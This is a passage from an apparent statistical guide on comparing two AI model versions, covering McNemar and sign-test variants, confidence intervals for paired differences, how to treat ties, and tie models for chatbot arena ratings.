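In Example B, the chance of 50 or fewer heads in 120 tosses is 4.1%, so the exact two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.082. The mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed result, so its p-value is lower by the chance of exactly 50 heads, 0.014, which gives 0.069.

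These four versions ignore the ties. The unconditional exact test, which Suissa and Shuster published in 1991, uses the total number of prompts as well:

1. Calculate z = (b − c)/√(b + c) for the observed data.
2. Assume some decisive rate ψ and no true difference, so that each prompt is a win with probability ψ/2, a loss with probability ψ/2 and otherwise a tie.
3. Add up the probabilities of all possible results with a z at least as far from zero as the observed one.
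4. Repeat for every ψ between 0 and 1, and take the largest answer as the p-value.

The paired bootstrap can also give a p-value. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, uses 10,000 redraws. It finds the share of redraws with a difference at or below zero and the share at or above zero, then doubles the smaller share to get the p-value.

The table gives the results for Example B, and for the same data with one loss changed to a win:

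| Version | p for 70 v 50 | p for 71 v 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.068 | 0.045 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.083 | 0.055 |
| Exact | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| Mid-p | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| Unconditional exact | 0.071 | 0.046 |
| Paired bootstrap | about 0.074 | about 0.049 |

Example B is not significant at the 5% level under any of the six tests. With 71 wins and 49 losses, the difference is still not significant under the exact and corrected tests but is significant under the others, although the bootstrap result is so close to the threshold that it could change with the random draws.

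### Why the exact test is conservative

With five decisive pairs, the two-sided exact test has only three possible p-values: 0.0625 if all five go the same way, 0.375 for a 4–1 split and 1 for a 3–2 split. None is below 0.05, so a significant result at that level requires at least six decisive pairs, which give a p-value of 0.031 if they all go the same way.

With more decisive pairs, the possible p-values are closer together, but they still rarely equal 0.05. With ten pairs, a 9–1 split gives 0.021 and an 8–2 split gives 0.109, so a team that rejects below 0.05 is running a test with a false positive rate of 2.1%. Even with the 120 decisive pairs of Example B, the new version has to win by at least 72 to 48 to reach significance, and the false positive rate is 3.5%. The test therefore has less power than it would if its false positive rate were the full 5%.

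The other versions give p-values that are too small when there are very few decisive pairs. If there are four decisive pairs and all favour the new version, the chi-squared p-value is 0.046, even though four tosses of a fair coin all match 12.5% of the time. The bootstrap does slightly worse, giving about 0.04, because resampling from pairs that include no losses can never produce a loss. *Lost in the Request* therefore uses the exact test for its right-or-wrong questions. In its 114 comparisons, the median number of decisive pairs was 18, and 20 comparisons had fewer than ten.

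### Evidence on error rates and power

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. They went through every possible outcome in each scenario instead of simulating. The last column below gives the number of pairs needed to detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, averaged over 15 settings:

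| Version | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 4.3% | 5.37% | 42 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.57% | 50 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.67% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Unconditional exact | 3.7% | 4.95% | 43 |

The chi-squared test's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by much. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, although no theorem guarantees this. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, which can be calculated in a spreadsheet, or the chi-squared test if slightly too many false positives are acceptable. They advise against using the exact and corrected tests in any situation.

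The exact test loses less power on larger benchmarks. Kotawala simulated 500 pairs in five settings, each with a true difference that should give 80% power. Median power was 79% for the chi-squared, mid-p and bootstrap tests and 76% for the exact and corrected tests. In their worst settings, the exact and corrected tests missed the 80% target by about 10 points and the others by 5 or 6. In Example B, switching to the exact test raises the number of questions needed to detect a 2-point gain from about 2,350 to about 2,450.

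Fagerland and colleagues go too far in ruling out the exact test. Their 4.95% for the mid-p test is an average over all the numbers of decisive pairs possible in a scenario. With exactly eight decisive pairs, a 7–1 split is significant under the mid-p test, yet a fair coin gives a split at least that lopsided 7% of the time. The exact test keeps the false positive rate below 5% for any number of decisive pairs, which is a good reason to use it when there are few of them and a false positive would do serious harm. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses it to compare safe and unsafe labels on the same prompts. For most other comparisons, mid-p is the better default, and with a few hundred decisive pairs it is almost identical to the chi-squared test.

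### A borderline case

The choice of test can decide a result, as it did in the HellaSwag comparison between gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B. Gemma led by 0.46 points, with 295 decisive pairs to Llama's 249. Kotawala's chi-squared and mid-p tests both gave p-values of 0.049, the exact test gave 0.054, and the bootstrap interval included zero. Among the seven closest comparisons on that leaderboard, this was the only one where the tests disagreed.

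The evidence is the same whichever test a team runs. If gemma had won one of the questions Llama won, all the p-values would have been below 0.05, and if Llama had won one of gemma's, all would have been above it. The bootstrap result is even more fragile, because about 2.5% of redraws should show no lead for gemma. That is right at the cutoff, so a different random seed could reverse the result.

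A team should still name its test before it sees the data. If it runs several and reports the lowest p-value, this amounts to always using the most lenient test, and the exact test's guarantee no longer applies. Choosing among these versions does little harm, because even the chi-squared test has a false positive rate close to 5%. But the team could also switch to a one-sided test, which would halve the exact p-value from 0.054 to 0.027. Readers cannot tell how many tests the team considered unless it recorded its choice beforehand.

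### An interval that agrees with the test

A p-value of 0.06 next to a 95% interval that excludes zero will confuse readers. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can exclude zero even when the chi-squared p-value is above 0.05, because it uses a slightly smaller variance than the test (ψ − δ² instead of ψ). Suppose two versions answer 20 questions, and the new one wins eight and loses two. The chi-squared p-value is 0.058, but the usual interval runs from 2 to 58 points.

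One remedy is an adjustment that Bonett and Price published in 2012. It adds one win and one loss to the data before calculating the interval:

- adjusted difference: d = (b − c)/(N + 2)
- adjusted decisive rate: r = (b + c + 2)/(N + 2)
- 95% interval: d ± 1.96 √((r − d²)/(N + 2))

This gives −1 to 56 points for the 20 questions, which agrees with the test, and −0.2 to 4.2 points for Example B. *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) adopts this adjustment because several studies had found that the usual interval contains the true value too rarely.

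The test and the interval do not always agree. If five pairs out of 1,000 are decisive and all favour the new version, the mid-p value is 0.031 but the Bonett–Price interval includes zero. A score interval avoids this because it consists of the values of δ that a McNemar-type test would not reject. For Example B, Tango's 1998 score interval runs from −0.1 to 4.2 points and agrees with the chi-squared test. *Paired contrasts*, the guide to the R package ratesci, which computes such intervals, recommends a skewness-corrected version and reports a matching p-value alongside it. The guide also covers intervals derived from Newcombe's work, which have no corresponding test.

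To match the exact test, a team can calculate an exact interval for the decisive win share. In Example B, this interval runs from 49% to 67%. It includes 50%, which is consistent with the exact p-value of 0.082. Fay's software reports the same interval in terms of the odds ratio, the ratio of wins to losses. Putting the ends of the win-share interval into δ = ψ(2w − 1), with ψ at the observed 12%, gives a rough interval for δ of −0.2 to 4.1 points, but this calculation treats the decisive rate as known. *Confidence intervals for difference in proportions for matched pairs* addresses this problem with intervals for δ itself that are compatible with the exact test.

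Approximate 95% intervals can contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In one example in *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021), this coverage fell as low as 84% for Tango's method and 91% for Bonett and Price's.

### Benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions

Bowyer and colleagues argue against using the normal approximation for small benchmarks, which are increasingly common because expert-written questions are expensive. The approximation fails most obviously when two versions agree on all of, say, 30 questions. The usual interval for δ then runs from zero to zero, as if the versions were certain to agree on every future question. The Bonett–Price interval runs from about −9 to +9 points.

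To measure the problem, Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even for a single model's accuracy on 100 questions, nominally 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. In the paired simulations, the normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage at small sizes. Their alternative is Bayesian:

1. Draw 10,000 combinations of the two accuracies and the correlation between the models' results from a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing the data. The prior treats all accuracies as equally likely and favours positive correlations.
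2. Weight each combination by how probable it makes the observed table of right and wrong answers.
3. Redraw combinations in proportion to these weights.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences in accuracy.

This also gives the probability that the new version is better, which a p-value does not. Bowyer and colleagues argue that nobody can say in advance how large a benchmark must be for the normal approximation to work, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use.

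Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies in their main simulations from the same prior that the Bayesian method assumes. This favours the method, because it guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. They also tried mismatched priors and found that coverage generally remained at least as good as with the normal approximation.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) agrees with the criticism but prefers a different remedy. In simulations on artificial data and samples from real benchmarks, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian paired method, controlled false positives better and ran much faster. The Bayesian method also got worse beyond about 125 questions, probably because few of its 10,000 draws fit a larger data set closely. No bootstrap interval reached its stated coverage on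 paired right-or-wrong data, even with 100 questions. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval with a mid-p test for comparisons of 15 to 100 questions. The accompanying evalstats software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

Neither remedy makes a small benchmark more sensitive. With 30 questions and a decisive rate of 10%, a team can expect three decisive pairs, which is too few for any of the six tests to reach the 5% level.

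## Ties in the sign test: drop them, split them or count them

The sign test and McNemar's test both set ties aside. In Example A the judge called 400 of the 1,000 comparisons ties, and none of them affects the p-value. A team might object to discarding 40% of its data. It could instead credit each version with half of the ties, or treat a tie as a failure to improve and ask whether the new version won on more than half of all prompts. The answers are very different:

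| Treatment of ties | Calculation | z | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 330 wins in 600 | 2.45 | 0.014 |
| Give each side half, and treat the total as coin tosses | 530 wins in 1,000 | 1.90 | 0.058 |
| Give each side half, and use the actual variance | average score of 0.53 | 2.46 | 0.014 |
| Count them against the new version | 330 wins in 1,000 | −10.8 | no support |

Counting ties against the new version gives it no support because it won on only 33% of the prompts. This method requires it to win on most prompts, which is much harder than winning more often than it loses. The two half-credit results are more puzzling because they differ even though they come from the same scores.

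### Half credit with the wrong variance

Splitting the ties adds 200 points to each side, so the new version has 530 and the old one 470. The lead is still 60 and δ is still 6 percentage points, so only the estimate of the noise changes.

Each decisive pair behaves like a fair coin toss that adds +1 or −1 to the lead, with a variance of 1. A tie adds zero and contributes no variance. With 600 decisive pairs, the standard deviation of the lead is √600, or 24.5, so a lead of 60 gives a z of 2.45. The coin-toss formula treats all 1,000 prompts as tosses, which raises the standard deviation to √1,000, or 31.6, and lowers z to 1.90. This z is too small by a factor of √ψ, where ψ is the share of pairs that are decisive, here 0.6.

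Half credit works with the correct variance:

1. Score each prompt 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average is 0.53.
2. These scores are half as spread out as +1, 0 and −1, so their variance is a quarter of ψ − δ², or 0.1491.
3. The standard error of the average is √(0.1491/1,000), or 0.0122.
4. The average lies 0.03 above one half, so z is 0.03/0.0122, or 2.46.

Methods that work with the average score can therefore give half credit for ties. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves this for a test that recalculates the evidence after each human judgment. Its guarantee on false positives depends only on the average score, so it holds whether or not some judgments are ties.

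The coin-toss formula makes the test too strict. With 40% ties, its false positive rate is about 1.1% instead of 5%, and detecting the 6-point difference in Example A with 80% power would take about 1,890 judgments instead of 1,300. The test loses far more power when most pairs are ties. In Example B, splitting the 880 ties gives the new version 510 out of 1,000 and reduces z from 1.83 to 0.63. Detecting a 2-point gain would then take about 12,700 questions instead of 2,350.

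Some machine-learning researchers split ties evenly between two methods when they compare them on a collection of data sets, with each data set counted as a win, loss or tie. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends splitting because ties "support the null-hypothesis". In one example from the paper, a tuned version of a decision-tree program wins on ten data sets, loses on two and ties on two. Splitting the ties gives 11 wins out of 14, which reaches the paper's tabulated threshold for significance at the 0.05 level. The table is slightly lenient, because the exact two-sided p-value for 11 out of 14 is 0.057. Dropping the ties leaves ten wins out of 12, with a p-value of 0.039.

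*ECA-BLS* (2026), which introduces a new learning system, applies the same rule to 26 data sets and requires 18 wins. Suppose a method won on nine of them, lost on none and tied on 17. Discarding one tie and splitting the other 16 would give it 17 wins, one short of the threshold. Dropping all the ties would instead leave nine wins and no losses, and nine tosses of a fair coin all match only 0.4% of the time.

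A tie suggests that two methods perform similarly on that data set, but it isn't evidence for or against the sign test's null hypothesis, which is that wins and losses are equally likely.

### Why the standard test drops ties

In 1946, Dixon and Mood proposed splitting ties, with half credit to each side, while a 1951 textbook by Dixon and Massey advised dropping them. Hemelrijk (1952), in *A Theorem on the Sign Test When Ties Are Present*, proved that dropping ties is at least as powerful as splitting them and using coin-toss thresholds at the same significance level. The proof shows that, for any number of ties, every result that is significant after splitting is also significant after dropping.

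Splitting ties can also raise the p-value. If the new version wins six of ten comparisons, loses none and ties four, dropping the ties gives an exact p-value of 0.031. Splitting them gives eight wins out of ten and a p-value of 0.109. Hemelrijk also noted that the gap in power grows with the share of ties.

Another option is to break each tie at random. This makes the coin-toss formula correct, because a coin toss now decides each tie, but it adds noise. In Example A, the new version's total would vary around 530 with a standard deviation of 10. The result would be significant about 48% of the time, depending only on how the ties fell. Putter proved in 1955 that random tie-breaking reduces the power of the one-sided sign test in both small and large samples.

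Putter's large-sample statistic is (wins − losses)/√(wins + losses), the z used for Example A. Krauth (1973), in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, nevertheless describes Putter's method as one that takes ties into account instead of omitting them. Both descriptions fit because, with the right variance, dropping ties and splitting them are the same large-sample test. If each tie counts as half a win, subtracting half the number of prompts from the total cancels the ties and leaves (wins − losses)/2. Dividing that by the correct standard deviation, √(wins + losses)/2, gives the sign test's z.

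Dropping the ties also preserves the exact test's guarantee on false positives. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that test changes to themselves on a benchmark, proves this by separating the chance of getting a given number of decisive pairs from the chance that those pairs split in a given way. The tie rate affects only the first.

Krauth argued that for large samples Putter's one-sided test is uniformly most powerful, meaning that no other test with the same false positive rate is more likely to detect a difference, whatever its size. Irle and Klosener (1980) corrected this result in *Note on the Sign Test in the Presence of Ties* and showed that no such best test exists for certain hypotheses, so other ways of weighting ties might do better in some cases.

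Coakley and Heise compared many versions of the sign test in 1996. For two-sided tests they recommended Putter's statistic, according to Dey, Manjourides and Randles (2019), in *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests*. (The formula that Dey and colleagues print lacks the square root. Anyone who copied it would get a z of 0.1 for Example A instead of 2.45.)

Coakley and Heise also proposed a one-sided test that gives the new version two thirds of each tie. Knut Wittkowski objected that this test is biased and that the weight should be one half, which would make it Putter's test. With a weight of two thirds, an unusually high number of ties raises the new version's score even if it wins and loses equally often, so a change in the tie rate can look like an improvement.

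### Does the trinomial test recover information from ties?

Bian, McAleer and Wong (2010), in *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties*, argue that the sign test has low power because it ignores the ties. Their alternative works as follows:

1. Calculate the lead, d = wins − losses.
2. Estimate the tie rate as the observed share of ties, t.
3. Suppose that the versions are equally good, so that each prompt is a tie with probability t, a win with probability (1 − t)/2 and a loss with the same probability.
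4. Add up the probabilities of all combinations of wins, losses and ties that give a lead of at least d.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) used this test to analyse people's preferences between two kinds of model, because many of them had no preference.

The trinomial test appears much more powerful than the exact one-sided sign test in simulations by Bian and colleagues. With ten pairs, each with a 45% chance of a win, a 5% chance of a loss and a 50% chance of a tie, they report a power of 0.532 for the trinomial test and 0.353 for the sign test.

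Almost all of that gain comes from two outcomes where the trinomial test accepts slightly weaker evidence than the exact sign test does. One is six wins, one loss and three ties, and the other is four wins, no losses and six ties. The trinomial test counts both as significant and the exact test does not, because its one-sided p-value is 0.0625 in each case. A fair coin gives at least six heads in seven tosses 8 times in 128, and four heads in four tosses once in 16.

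This is defensible because the exact test is so conservative here. When half of all pairs are ties and the versions are equally good, the simulations give false positive rates of 1.3% for the sign test and 3.3% for the trinomial test, both below the 5% limit. But the mid-p test makes the same gain without using the ties. Its one-sided p-values for the two extra outcomes are 0.035 and 0.031, so both are significant. With ten pairs, it rejects the null hypothesis for every outcome that the trinomial test does, and also for eight wins and two losses with no ties. Fagerland and colleagues had already found that mid-p recovers much of the power that the exact test loses.

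In large samples the trinomial test gives the same result as the sign test with ties dropped. Its standard deviation for the lead is √(n(1 − t)), where n is the number of pairs and t is the share that are ties. Since n(1 − t) is the number of decisive pairs, z for Example A is again 60/√600.

Bian and colleagues have a theorem that appears to contradict this. It says that the trinomial test is always at least as powerful as the sign test in large samples with ties, on one condition:

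critical z > √(number of decisive pairs) × (2w − 1)

Here w is the true decisive win share. The right-hand side is roughly the z that a team should expect if the difference is real, so the condition holds only when the expected z is below the threshold, which means the power is below one half. When the power is above one half, the same formulas give the sign test more power. The difference is tiny either way. For 1,300 judgments with the win and loss rates of Example A, both formulas give 80% power, to within a tenth of a percentage point. They differ only because one treats the number of ties as fixed and the other treats it as random.

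### Ties as evidence of no change

All these methods test whether wins are more common than losses. Some statisticians think this is often the wrong question. In *On Neutral Responses (Zeros) in the Sign Test*, Randles (2001) took up the long controversy over the role of ties. Dey and colleagues, including Randles, later argued that a tie usually means "no change" and should count in favour of the null hypothesis.

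In one example, a study tests whether a drug affects patients' heart rates. Of 20 patients, 15 had a faster heart rate after taking it, three had a slower one and two had no change. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.0075. If ten more patients had shown no change, the p-value would still be 0.0075, although the drug would have affected only 18 of 30 patients.

Dey and colleagues note that in some tests that use the ties, adding ties while holding wins and losses fixed generally lowers the p-value, so patients who do not respond strengthen the evidence for an effect. They list Suissa and Shuster's unconditional exact test as one example. Ties make little difference in a large evaluation such as Example B, where this test's p-value is close to that of the chi-squared test, which ignores them.

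Their preferred method is the median sign test. The median is the middle change when all the changes are ranked, and it is above zero only if more than half of all patients have an increase. For a one-sided test, the analyst counts ties as losses and compares the number of wins with the number of heads expected from tossing a fair coin once per patient. A teaching text, *The sign test for paired data*, gives the same method, on the grounds that equal scores are no evidence of change.

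The two-sided version needs an extra step because either increases or decreases might be in the majority. Dey and colleagues suppose that the more common kind of change has a true probability of exactly one half and take the tie rate from the data, up to a limit of one half. They then calculate how often the larger of the two counts would be at least as high as the observed one. With 15 increases and three decreases, the p-value rises quickly as ties are added:

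| Number of ties | p if ties are dropped | p in the median sign test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| 2 (the actual data) | 0.0075 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.0075 | 0.067 |
| 7 | 0.0075 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.0075 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 0.0075 | 0.96 |

Both columns are valid because they answer different questions. Dropping the ties tests whether increases are more common than decreases, and 15 to 3 is strong evidence that they are, however many patients have no change. The median test checks whether a typical patient's heart rate changes. With 12 ties, exactly half of the patients had an increase, which is no evidence that most patients would. Dey and colleagues accept that ties are irrelevant to which change is more common, and that an analyst asking that question should discard them.

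For two versions of one model, the typical outcome is rarely the right thing to test. A new version that gave better answers to 45% of prompts and worse answers to none would fail the median test, but most teams would release it. For right-or-wrong scores, the test can be impossible to pass. The old version in Example B got 250 of 1,000 questions wrong, so the new one could win on at most those 250, even if it answered every question correctly.

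Dey and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty in a study of 20 AIDS patients. Some had no detectable antigen in their blood before treatment, so their levels could only rise or stay the same. A tie means something different for them than for a patient whose level could have fallen. Dey and colleagues conclude that including the ties in that analysis would be problematic.

A large number of ties is informative, but a confidence interval for δ captures that information better than a median test does. In the earlier case of 50 wins and 70 losses on 1,000 questions, the new version failed a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. With the same wins and losses on 10,000 questions, 9,880 of them ties, the sign test's p-value would still be 0.07, but the 95% interval for δ would run from −0.41 to +0.01 points and the version would pass easily. The extra ties show that the gap is small, but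 they don't change the evidence about which version is ahead.

### Ties and the size of the lead

Medical researchers have had much the same argument about how to summarise wins and losses. *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* defines three measures:

- The win ratio is wins divided by losses.
- The win odds is the same ratio after giving each side half of the ties.
- The net benefit is the same as δ.

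Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, prefer the win odds to the win ratio in most cases. One of their examples is TRILUMINATE, a heart-valve repair trial that compared every treated patient with every untreated one. The treated patient did better in 11,348 comparisons, did worse in 7,643 and tied in 11,634.

| | Win ratio | Win odds | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
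| TRILUMINATE | 1.48 | 1.28 | 12 points |
| Example A | 1.22 | 1.13 | 6 points |
| Example B | 1.40 | 1.04 | 2 points |

The win ratio correctly describes the comparisons that had a winner. Ajufo and colleagues say that ignoring the ties markedly overestimates the effect, which is a fair warning to readers who take the win ratio as a summary of all patients. Switching to the win odds does not weaken the evidence for a difference. The win odds also adds no information beyond δ. *Predicting Win‐Loss Probabilities for Composite Time‐to‐Event Outcomes* gives the conversion as (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), which for Example A is 1.06/0.94, or 1.13.

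The same distinction matters for human preferences between language models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) recalculated the leads between pairs of models after dropping ties, splitting them, and counting them against one model. Including ties made the smaller leads even smaller, and the paper describes estimates without ties as optimistic, which is true of the lead over all prompts. If 21% of judgments are ties, the paper's median rate for closely matched models, a 10-point lead among decisive judgments is a 7.9-point lead overall. But including ties also lowers the variance, so a test that uses the correct variance gives the same strength of evidence with or without them.

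### Ties that a team creates itself

Some ties arise because the scoring is too coarse to show a difference. According to Bian and colleagues, Wittkowski argued in 1989 that analysts should consider including ties that come from rounding, but that ties reflecting a real absence of difference add no useful information about direction. The simplest remedy for coarse scoring is to use finer scores where they exist.

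*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI agents on research tasks, rounds scores to three decimals before deciding which agent won. This leaves only 4 of 168 comparisons tied on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other, so how ties are treated can hardly matter. Rounding to one decimal could create many more ties. Demšar advises against rounding scores to one or two decimals before a Wilcoxon test, which ranks differences by size, because the ties reduce the test's power.

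A more damaging habit is to count a win only when the difference on a data set is statistically significant and call everything else a tie. Demšar imagines one algorithm beating another on all of 1,000 data sets, never by a significant amount. Any single win could be luck, but together they would be overwhelming evidence that the first algorithm is better. Counting only significant wins would discard that evidence and record 1,000 ties.

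### Choosing a method and reporting the result

The team should choose the method that fits the claim it wants to make, before it sees the results:

| Question | Method | Answer in Example A |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new version win more often than it loses? | Drop the ties and run a sign or McNemar test | Yes, p = 0.014 |
| How large is its lead over all prompts? | Estimate δ, with ties as zero and variance ψ − δ² | 6 points (95% interval 1.2 to 10.8) |
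| Is it no worse than the old version by more than a margin? | Compare the interval for δ with the margin | Yes, for any margin |
| Does it give a better answer on most prompts? | Count ties with losses and test wins against one half | No, it wins on 33% |

Most release decisions depend on the first three questions. The last is suited to a public claim such as "most users will get a better answer". None of them requires splitting the ties and analyzing the total as if it came from coin tosses.

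*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) is a good example of matching the test to the claim. It tests whether changing the software around a coding model changes its results. One outcome is a score between zero and one for each task. The paper drops ties in this score and runs an exact sign test because its hypothesis, fixed in advance, is about direction. It also reports the average scores because the sign test ignores the size of each difference.

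A single "win rate" is not enough, because the term has several meanings. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* divides wins by all comparisons and counts a tie as a win for neither side, which would give the new version in Example A a win rate of 33%. Dropping the ties gives 55%, and half credit gives 53%. A half-credit score, like a pair of headline accuracies, also does not determine the strength of the evidence. A score of 53% on 1,000 prompts could mean 530 wins and 470 losses (z = 1.90) or 60 wins, no losses and 940 ties (z = 7.7).

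The team should always report the numbers of wins, losses and ties, so that readers can run whichever test they prefer. It should also report δ and the decisive win share, and state the method behind any interval, because Emerson and Simon (1979) found in *Another Look at the Sign Test When Ties are Present* that some treatments of ties lead to unusual confidence intervals. A full report for Example A would give 330 wins, 270 losses and 400 ties; δ = 6.0 points, with a 95% Bonett–Price interval of 1.2 to 10.8; a decisive win share of 55%, with a 95% interval of 51% to 59%; and p = 0.014 from a two-sided sign test with ties dropped.

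## What a tie means in human and AI judgments

A sign test treats all 400 ties in Example A alike, but ties can arise in several ways:

| How the tie arises | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Both answers are right, or both are good | The prompt is too easy to separate the versions, and changing versions gains nothing on it |
| Both answers are wrong, or both are bad | The prompt is too hard for either version, though one bad answer may still be better than the other |
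| The judge sees no difference | The answers are equally good, or the judge cannot tell which is better |
| The judge's choice flips when the answers swap places | The order decided the verdict, so it is no evidence for either version |
| The gap between two scores is below a threshold | The threshold may be hiding a small real difference |
| The scale has too few steps | Rounding may be hiding a real difference that finer scores would show |

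A tie can be the right verdict for one pair of answers and the wrong one for another. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examines AI judges that favour answers with citations. When two answers had the same content and only one displayed sources, GPT-5.5 picked the one with sources 85.8% of the time on one set of questions, although the correct verdict was a tie. Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed this preference, but they also produced ties where there was a real difference. In 100 other pairs, the answer with citations had a missing or weakened reasoning step, and two human annotators both preferred the answer without citations in 91 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the answer without citations 71.5% of the time when told to put correctness first, and called the rest ties. GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time under the strictest instructions,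 which Zhao and colleagues meant as a stress test.

### Changing the rule without changing the models

Suppose that the judge in Example A also reported how strong each preference was. The new version was much better on 130 prompts and slightly better on 200, while the old one was much better on 90 and slightly better on 180. The results depend on what the team counts as a tie:

| Rule | Wins / losses / ties | ψ | Decisive win share | δ | p |
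|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tie option (assuming the 400 ties would split evenly) | 530 / 470 / 0 | 100% | 53% | 6 points | 0.058 |
| Tie option | 330 / 270 / 400 | 60% | 55% | 6 points | 0.014 |
| Only "much better" counts | 130 / 90 / 780 | 22% | 59% | 4 points | 0.007 |

The models and their answers are the same in every row. Ignoring slight preferences lowers the p-value because they split almost evenly, 200 to 180, and added mostly noise. If the strong preferences had split 110 to 90 and the slight ones 220 to 180, ignoring the slight ones would have raised the p-value to 0.16.

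A team therefore cannot compare a decisive win share of 59% under one tie rule with 55% under another. It also cannot use a pilot's decisive rate to plan an evaluation with a different tie rule.

### Draws in chatbot arenas

Arenas are websites where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best known one, which gave undecided users two buttons, "tie" and "both are bad". Arenas turn the votes into ratings, often with methods from chess. When updating ratings, Chatbot Arena treated a draw as both a win and a loss for each model, in effect half a win, which pulls the two ratings together.

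Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether a draw means two models are equally good. They used 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on search agents and 30,000 on models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. For each of four rating systems, they went through the votes in order, predicted each result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings.

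Ignoring draws in the updates improved the predictions, even though the results to be predicted still included draws. The average relative gain in accuracy ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% across the four systems. With Elo, the chess system, accuracy on the search data rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come simply from using less data.

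To find out what draws depend on, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were more likely on queries that scored 0 for difficulty (risk ratio 1.37) and on those that scored 0 for subjectivity (1.35). The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect. The risk ratio stayed near 1 except in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, where it was between 0.89 and 0.96.

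This is good evidence that a rating system should not treat every draw as a sign of equal ability, but it does not settle how to test two versions on a fixed set of prompts. A rating system has to predict the next vote between any two of many models on a new query. When two versions answer the same prompts, an easy prompt is easy for both and gives neither an advantage. The sign test drops the resulting draws, while δ still includes them.

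### Models that give ties their own probability

Arena ratings usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and sets the probability that model 1 beats model 2 at π₁/(π₁ + π₂). It has no place for ties. Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967 by supposing that a judge perceives a difference, which varies from one comparison to the next, and calls a tie when that difference is below a threshold:

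- P(win) = π₁ / (π₁ + θπ₂)
- P(loss) = π₂ / (θπ₁ + π₂)
- P(tie) = (θ² − 1)π₁π₂ / [(π₁ + θπ₂)(θπ₁ + π₂)]

The parameter θ is at least 1, and larger values raise the threshold and produce more ties. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to the Bradley–Terry model.

In 1970 Davidson proposed an alternative in which ties leave the odds between a win and a loss untouched. With D = π₁ + π₂ + ν√(π₁π₂), the probabilities are:

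- P(win) = π₁ / D
- P(loss) = π₂ / D
- P(tie) = ν√(π₁π₂) / D

Both models fit Example A exactly, since each has two adjustable numbers and the result has only two free shares. But they imply different strengths, and so does half-win scoring:

| Treatment of ties | Strength ratio π₁/π₂ | Tie parameter | Predicted win share without a tie option | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 1.13 | none | 53.0% | 21 |
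| Rao–Kupper | 1.15 | θ = 2.34 | 53.6% | 25 |
| Davidson | 1.22 | ν = 1.34 | 55.0% | 35 |

In Davidson's model, the strength ratio for two versions is wins divided by losses, here 330/270, so ignoring the draws gives the same 35-point gap. Counting each draw as half a win shrinks the gap to 21 points. This shrinkage may explain part of the gain Tang and colleagues got from ignoring draws.

The choice among these models does not affect the test of two versions. In both tie models, if the strengths are equal, a win is as likely as a loss and the tie rate can take any value, as in the sign test. For Example A, comparing the best fit with the best equal-strength fit gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 6.01 in either model, and its square root is the same 2.45 as before. The tie models are more useful for ranking many AI models, because a tie with a strong opponent is then evidence of strength.

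Choosing between Davidson's tie model and Rao and Kupper's requires votes on many pairs of AI models with different gaps in strength, because both tie models fit any single pair perfectly. The weak link between rating gaps and draws in the arena data is consistent with both, since neither predicts a strong link. Suppose that 35% of votes between equal AI models are ties. If one is instead strong enough to win 76% of decisive votes, the tie rate falls only to about 32% in Davidson's model and 30% in Rao and Kupper's. The findings on difficulty and subjectivity are a bigger problem for both tie models, because a single tie parameter predicts the same tie rate for every kind of query.

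Current leaderboards still use simpler methods. LMArena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, released its ranking code as a package called Arena-Rank, which fits a Bradley–Terry model with an extension for features such as writing style. According to Arena's policy page *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, its rankings use this package. Bradley–Terry has no tie parameter, so anyone using it has to drop ties or convert them into full or fractional wins and losses before fitting.

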